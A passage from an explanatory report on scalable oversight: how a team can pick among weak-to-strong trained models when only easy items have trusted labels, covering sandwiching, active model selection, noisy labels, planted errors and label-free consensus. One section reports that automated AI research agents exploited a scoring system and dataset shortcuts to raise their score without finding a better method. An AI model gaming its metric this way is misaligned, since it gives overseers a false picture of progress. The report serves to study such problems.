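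The evidence covers one task, tiny training sets and models that are weak by current standards. The shifted datasets also differ from the familiar ones in many ways besides difficulty, so a shift from easy to hard problems in one subject could well change the ranking of configurations less.

### Methods found by automated researchers

Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study, from April 2026, is closer to the maths team's problem because its candidates are weak-to-strong methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days (800 hours in total), raised PGR on chat preferences to 0.97, from the 0.23 reached by human tuning. The work cost about $18,000.

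Wen and colleagues tried two ideas on maths and coding, and only one worked on both. They say the other failed on coding because it relied heavily on the strong student's own judgement before any training, which was much weaker for code than for maths. They kept the ideas fixed but retuned the hyperparameters on each new task, so the results show whether a method transfers, but not whether a configuration chosen on chat data would have remained a good one.

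Transfer to a large model was less successful. The researchers adapted one of the agents' ideas, which had reached 0.78 on chat data, to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. This was the most realistic test so far of a method chosen on small models, and the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The method uses the untrained student's preferences to correct the weak labels, and on the production data these preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting the preferences would help, but this hasn't been tried.

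The coding task's test problems were harder than its training problems, but it was not a direct test of choosing on easy items because the agents had unlimited scoring on the test set. The researchers acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set. The agents also found several ways to exploit the scoring system and raise their PGR without finding a better method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited their oracle to 20 queries per method because unrestricted access to the target data can make results meaningless.

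Some shortcuts still worked on the shifted test sets, because the hard items were produced in similar ways to the easy ones and shared the same patterns. On maths, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem is often the correct one. On coding, they grouped solutions by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often right. A candidate that depends on such shortcuts would keep its high rank from easy to hard items inside the experiment, but could lose it on solutions from another source. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, because a shifted split of the old one wasn't enough.

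### The missing experiment

None of the studies described so far chooses among weak-to-strong configurations using only trusted labels on easy items and then measures the regret on hard ones. The image studies don't train on a weaker model's labels, the easy-to-hard studies vary the training data, and Anthropic's agents had scores from the hard items. The experiment wouldn't be difficult to run, because Wen and colleagues have released their code and datasets, and each of their fine-tuning runs takes less than two hours.

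An experimenter could train students on weak labels for coding problems of every difficulty, saving ten checkpoints from each of 30 runs. This would produce a pool of 300 candidates, like the one in the maths example, in less than 60 hours of computing. The experimenter should finalise the pool before looking at any true labels, because dropping candidates that do badly on hard problems would already be a form of oracle selection.

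The next step is to compare several ways of choosing from the same 300 candidates:

| Choice based on | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| 200 easy items with true labels | The regret of the rule in question |
| 200 hard items with true labels | How much of that regret comes from having few labels |
| 2,000 hard items with weak labels | Whether the experts' work is worth its cost |
| Nothing (random choice) | How much there was to lose |

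The comparison between the top two rows matters most. If both had a regret of 3 points, the remedy would be more labels. If the regret were 3 points for easy items and 0.5 for hard ones, the easy items themselves would be misleading. The experimenter could average the results over many sets of 200 to reduce the effect of chance, and should use one part of the hard items to find the best candidate and another to measure the regret. If two candidates disagree on 15% of hard items, testing them on 2,000 items gives a standard error of about 0.9 points for the difference between them.

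Results should also be reported separately for each pool of candidates. Easy labels might be reliable for choosing the better of two methods but useless for choosing a seed or a checkpoint, as the ten configurations suggest. One task also isn't enough, because all the redrawn trusted sets from one task share the same 300 candidates, so a single lucky checkpoint could decide the outcome. Repeating the work on ten tasks would take less than 600 hours at the same rate, which is less than the agents spent on their search.

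The cheap version of this experiment defines easy items by the difficulty grades that come with the problems. A better version would have human annotators label the problems, keep only the labels they would vouch for, and hold back verified answers for the rest. People would also supply the weak training labels in some runs. If student models copy people more readily than small models, regret should be larger in those runs, and an experiment that used only small models as supervisors would miss this increase.

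## How can the choice be improved when few hard labels exist?

A team that can't wait for that experiment can still improve its choice. Its experts can't confidently mark the hard solutions in their usual time, but a panel with several days might settle a few of them. A hurried expert may still be right more often than not, and the team already knows the answers to some hard problems. These options differ a lot in cost and in how they fail.

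### Grading the trusted items

The check that takes the least work uses labels the team already has. The team sorts the trusted items into grades of difficulty and compares the candidates within each grade. Suppose there are six grades, and the experts can label the easiest four.

| Grade | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 90% | 7 |
| 2 | 93% | 87% | 6 |
| 3 | 87% | 83% | 4 |
| 4 | 79% | 78% | 1 |
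| 5 (no labels) | 69% | 72% | −3 |
| 6 (no labels) | 57% | 65% | −8 |

A wins every labelled grade, so a team that only checks whether the order is stable would choose A. If grades 5 and 6 are equally common in use, that choice has a regret of 5.5 points. The team would miss the warning that A's lead shrinks from 7 points to 1 by the last labelled grade.

A small trusted set can't reliably show whether one candidate's lead over another shrinks as items get harder. With 50 items in each of four difficulty grades and candidates that disagree on 12% of them, the lead at each grade has a standard error of about 5 points. A trend of −2 points per grade has a standard error of about 2.2, so it could easily be chance. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 240 items per grade, or almost 1,000 in all. The check requires nothing extra, but with 200 items it can detect only large reversals.

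The team also has to grade the hard items to tell how far they lie beyond grade 4. Textbook levels are easy to get but are often a poor guide to what models find hard. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) sort items without any true labels. They first set aside the items on which the weak model has low confidence, which they take to contain only patterns too hard for it. Among the rest, they look for items whose internal representations resemble those of the hard items. These "overlap" items should contain both an easy pattern, which lets the weak model label them correctly, and a hard one, which the student can learn.

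Overlap items are poor at showing which candidate has learned the hard pattern, because a candidate that has learned only the easy pattern also gets them right. They are still useful for training, since they can be labeled and resemble the hard items. Shin and colleagues used them to choose training data, but their first step, grading by the weak model's confidence, is probably more useful for choosing a validation set. That step can also go wrong, because a weak model may be confidently mistaken about a solution with a subtle gap.

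### Rehearsing with weaker labellers

The rehearsal described earlier hides the labels of medium items. A more realistic version has less expert people build the easy set. For example, graduate students mark only the solutions they feel sure about, and the team uses those marks to choose a candidate. Professors then mark the solutions the students declined, and the team calculates the regret. This version includes effects that hiding labels by grade misses, such as the students' confident mistakes and the topics they avoid.

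The idea is close to sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021 and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) adopts. A sandwiching experiment uses a model that is more capable at some task than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the result once the non-experts think they have succeeded. Researchers repeat this with different methods of supervision, hoping to find one that works on the first attempt, because outside the experiment no expert will be available to correct it. For the maths team, the method being tested is the selection rule.

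Bowman and colleagues tried the idea on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU contains exam questions that often need specialist knowledge, and QuALITY asks about stories of some 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. People who could chat with an unreliable language model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with 100 questions and five participants per task. The researchers also excluded one participant from each group who had scored far higher unaided than the others (84% against 57% on MMLU), because the design requires people who lack something the model has.

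None of this measures selection regret, because the study used one fixed model rather than choosing among candidates. Two features of the design are still useful for a rehearsal. The team should check that its weaker labellers are in fact weaker, since otherwise the items they decline won't be meaningfully hard. And a time limit can turn an expert into a weaker labeller. Labelling 300 solutions at five minutes each takes 25 hours. If the experts vouch for 200 of them and then spend four hours on each of the other 100, the rehearsal takes another 400 hours.

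A time limit mainly makes long items hard, whereas students also struggle with items that require knowledge they lack. A selection rule that passes both kinds of rehearsal deserves more trust than one that has passed only one. As with any rehearsal, though, the step from students to professors may differ from the step from professors to problems that no professor can judge.

Researchers still use sandwiching with newer systems. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to "vibe coding", in which users describe software in ordinary language and a model builds it. The paper measures success by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve when they supervise the model. A selection study could use the same setup, with both groups choosing from the same pool of candidates.

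### Labelling only the disagreements

If the team can get some confident labels on hard items, it should use them where the candidates disagree, since the other items can't affect which one is ahead. Suppose A and B give different marks to 15% of 1,000 hard solutions. Labels for those 150 items are enough to show which is more accurate on all 1,000. At four hours per label, labeling them takes 600 hours instead of 4,000.

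The team can often stop before labeling all 150 disputed items. If B is right on 90 of them, it leads by 3 points, and it will usually have the 76 wins it needs after about 126 labels. With only 40 labels, the team can estimate B's lead with a standard error of about 2 points if it picks the items at random from the disputed ones, compared with about 6 points if it picks them at random from all 1,000.

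More candidates mean more disputed items, which are items on which the candidates don't all agree. If three candidates disagree pairwise on 15%, 20% and 30% of items in a yes-or-no task, each disputed item splits exactly two of the three pairs, so the team would need labels for (15 + 20 + 30)/2 = 32.5% of the items. With 300 candidates, almost every item may be disputed. The team then has to discard the clearly weak candidates first, or use a method that decides after each label which item to label next.

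*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for classifiers, called CODA. It first uses the candidates' pooled predictions to estimate how often each candidate confuses one class with another. It then picks the item whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best, updates its estimates with that label and repeats. Across 26 tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time.

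On four of those tasks, the benchmark's own validation data, which came from another source, led to a regret of more than one point. On one of the four, Camelyon17, the tissue images from a new hospital, CODA had more cumulative regret over its first 100 labels than random labelling did. It also did worse than random labelling on CivilComments, where models look for toxic comments, and on CoLA, a language task, where its cumulative regret was six times as high. Kay and colleagues traced the CivilComments and CoLA failures to unbalanced classes combined with biased models. On CoLA, CODA ended up choosing a model that gave the same answer to every input.

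All three tasks have two classes, like the maths team's. If most attempts at hard problems are flawed, the team's classes will also be unbalanced, and a candidate that rejects nearly everything could benefit in the same way. The team could guard against this by comparing the finalists separately on solutions that turn out to be correct and on flawed ones.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which questions to label when comparing language models that write free text. It picks the question on which the models most likely to be best give the least similar answers. After each label, it raises the probability of being best more for models whose answers were closer to the correct one. On 23 datasets, the method found the best model with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. On the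 graduate-level questions of GPQA, it needed about 44% fewer labels to find a model within 0.1% of the best.

Stopping early can be risky, though. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the method was tested with just enough labels to pick the best model 70% of the time. In the worst 5% of runs, its choice scored at least 14.4% below the best model in relative terms, compared with 2.4% for random labelling. A few contested questions can favour a model that is poor overall, so a team that can afford only ten labels may do better to choose the questions at random.

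Some methods fill in each missing label with the one that most candidate models predict. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Validation Labels Do You Need?*, use a committee of candidates to label every validation item, then replace the least certain labels with true ones. On AGNews, a set of news articles, 387 true labels were enough, compared with the 2,000 that the usual method needs. For one of the better versions of the method, the table shows how many points lower the chosen model's test accuracy was than that of the model chosen with all the true labels.

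| Dataset | No true labels | 10% true | 20% true | 50% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 0.6 |

On the two sets of reviews, replacing a fifth of the committee's labels with true ones barely helped. The final ranking still used the committee's labels for the other four fifths, and those seem to have decided the result. Scoring the models on the true labels alone would probably have worked better.

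These methods all assume that someone can answer whatever question they pick, and Durmazkeser and colleagues explicitly leave out noisy or biased labels. For the maths team, the disputed solutions may be the ones the experts can't judge. Suppose the panel settles 75 of the 150 disputes, and B wins 50 of them. B is 25 items ahead with 75 undecided, so its true lead on the 1,000 items is anywhere from −5 to 10 percentage points. The panel's result supports choosing B only if the unsettled disputes resemble the settled ones.

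### Putting hard items in the validation set

*Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (Jain, Suggala and Shenoy, 2024) tests whether validation data should be easy or hard. It studies learned reweighting, a training method in which a second network weights each training item so that the resulting classifier does well on a validation set. The researchers first trained an ordinary classifier and ranked items by its margin, the probability it gave to the true class minus the highest probability it gave to any other class. Items with low margins counted as hard.

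| Validation set | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Easy items | 83.17% |
| Random items | 83.87% |
| Hard items | 85.09% |
| No reweighting | 84.11% |

Reweighting with easy validation items made the classifier less accurate here than no reweighting at all. The order of easy, random and hard validation items was the same on nearly all the datasets, including some with shifted test images. Differences in training data don't obviously explain this, because the version with easy validation items still had all the hard items to train on.

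Jain and colleagues also used images that are naturally hard, such as drawings and sculptures of the objects. Validating on some of these raised accuracy on the others from 46.1% to 49.1%, and on ordinary photographs by half a point. Adding the same images to the training data instead raised accuracy on the others only to 47.4% and lowered it on ordinary photographs. Unlike in the text experiments described earlier, hard labels were more useful here for validation than for training.

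This is strong evidence that the difficulty of validation items matters, but it doesn't show how much regret easy items cause when a team picks from finished candidates. In learned reweighting, the validation set influences every training step, so it affects the result far more than it would if it were only used to pick a finished model. The hard items also all had true labels, and items that are hard for a classifier may be easy for people. The 2025 and 2026 work on active selection is closer evidence because it studies the choice among finished models, and it finds that contested items are the most informative.

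The maths team can apply the lesson within its trusted set by concentrating on solutions that at least some candidates get wrong. It should recheck those labels first, because items that look hard are more likely to be mislabelled. If four of 200 trusted labels are wrong and all four are among the 40 items that separate the candidates, the error rate is 10% on those 40 items, compared with 2% overall. Jain and colleagues report the same weakness in their method for picking hard items, which isn't competitive when label noise is very high.

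### Using noisy labels on hard items

A team may get many doubtful labels for the price of one confident label. On a yes-or-no task, random label errors at rate e multiply every accuracy gap between candidates by 1 − 2e, just as random errors in a weak supervisor's labels do. Sampling noise stays about the same, so the number of items needed to detect a gap grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)².

| Error rate of the labels | A 5-point gap looks like | Items needed, compared with perfect labels |
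|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 points | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 3 points | 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 2 points | 6.3 times as many |
| 40% | 1 point | 25 times as many |

Collecting noisy labels can be a better use of expert time than collecting perfect ones. If an expert needs four hours to be certain of an answer but only half an hour to give one with a 20% error rate, four hours of work can produce eight noisy labels, which are together worth about 2.9 perfect ones. But the error rate that matters is the one on disputed items. If experts are wrong on 20% of hard items overall but on 40% of the disputed ones, the same eight labels are together worth only about a third of a perfect one.

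As with weak labels, the calculation breaks down when a candidate copies the labeller. If the labeller is right on 80% of hard items, an exact copy measures 100%, while a better model with 85% accuracy and independent mistakes measures only

0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71

or 71%, so the team picks the copy by a margin of 29 points.

The obvious precaution is to take the validation labels from a different source than the training labels. Suppose the copied supervisor is a small model that is right 80% of the time, and the team validates with human labellers who are equally accurate but make independent mistakes. The copy then scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, while the better model still scores 71%. The two models are now ranked correctly, although the true gap of 5 points shrinks to 3, as the formula predicts.

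A small amount of shared error can undo this. Labellers whose mistakes were independent of the supervisor's would repeat 20% of its errors by chance. If they repeat more than 27.5%, the copy ranks higher again. People and models trained on human writing could easily share that many errors. The team can roughly estimate the overlap by checking how often its labellers repeat the small model's errors on trusted items, though the few errors on these easy items may not be typical of those on hard ones.

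### Hard items with answers that can be checked

For some hard problems, the team can know the answer without being able to judge a solution. One way is to build the problem from its answer, such as by multiplying two large primes and then asking for the factors. Another is to use a recorded fact. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* used the gender of blog post authors, which people guessed poorly but the researchers could look up.

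Planted errors suit the maths team better. The team takes a solution, changes one step so that the argument no longer holds, and asks the candidates to mark both versions. Nobody needs to confirm that the original is correct, because the damaged version contains an error either way. The team then counts how often each candidate gives the original a higher chance of being correct than the damaged copy. Comparing pairs also stops a candidate from scoring well by rejecting everything. An expert only has to check that the change breaks the argument, which usually takes much less time than checking the whole solution.

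Some hard items can be labeled later. For example, a proof may pass a computer check, or a program that looked correct may fail when people use it. These labels are often excellent, but the team has to wait for them, and the items that get them aren't a random sample. People report bugs in programs they use a lot, and mathematicians formalize proofs they care about. The candidates must also not have seen the outcomes in training.

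The main weakness of all these items is that they may not resemble the real ones closely enough. A planted error may look clumsier than the gaps an expert leaves by accident, and a candidate could learn to spot clumsiness. Constructed problems also tend to be made by the same method. The automated researchers in the Qwen experiments found shortcuts that also worked on harder test items made in the same way, so success on such items doesn't always show skill.

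The team can test whether planted errors resemble natural ones on medium items, where it has trusted labels for both. Suppose candidate A catches 90% of the planted errors and 60% of the natural ones, while candidate B catches 80% and 75%. Planted errors would then give the wrong ranking on medium items, and the team would have no reason to rely on them for hard ones. If both kinds of error give the same ranking, planted errors in hard solutions are probably the best substitute for expert labels that most teams can afford, although they test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant.

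### Signals that need no labels

Agreement between models can reveal their accuracy if their mistakes are independent. Kay and colleagues build on a model of this kind that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to combine the opinions of doctors. In the simplest yes-or-no case, let c₁₂ be twice the share of items on which candidates 1 and 2 agree, minus one. If candidate 1 has accuracy a₁ and candidate 2 has accuracy a₂, then

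c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

With three candidates there are three such equations, and solving them gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose the three candidates agree on 74% (1 and 2), 66% (1 and 3) and 62% (2 and 3) of the hard items. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so 2a₁ − 1 = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, and candidate 1 is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for candidate 2 and 70% for candidate 3. The team has ranked all three on hard items without labels, assuming only that they do better than chance and err independently.

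This method fails completely when candidates copy the supervisor. Suppose candidate 1 is 90% accurate with independent mistakes, while candidates 2 and 3 both copy a supervisor that is 70% accurate. The copies agree with each other on every item and with candidate 1 on 66% of items. The formula then estimates accuracy at 100% for the copies and 66% for candidate 1. Li and Cai prove a related limit, that disagreements among weak supervisors show how their errors differ but not which errors they share.

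Consistency is another label-free signal. If a candidate gives opposite verdicts on two equivalent wordings of a solution, one verdict must be wrong. A candidate that does this on 10% of items can't have an average accuracy above 95% across the two wordings. Checking consistency can expose a bad candidate but can't confirm that one is good, because a model that always predicts what people would say may be perfectly consistent.

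Methods that look for consistent answers can also find the wrong concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports a test on pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was asked only which poem was better, and the label-free method did no better than guessing. Canavan and colleagues found a less contrived case in comments on news sites, where most methods picked out toxicity even when the prompt asked about a different feature. They also couldn't determine from their label-free probes which end of the scale meant "true", so they used the correct answers to set the direction.

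Kay and colleagues report that earlier methods for selecting models without labels often correlated weakly, or even negatively, with accuracy on the target data. Their starting estimate, which uses only the candidates' consensus, matched or beat the best of those methods on 20 of 26 tasks. CODA begins with this estimate and gradually corrects it with true labels. Removing the estimate raised regret considerably in the early rounds. A maths team could use consensus in the same way if its candidates come from different supervisors or training methods. If they all learned from one small model, their consensus may do little more than reproduce that model's answers.
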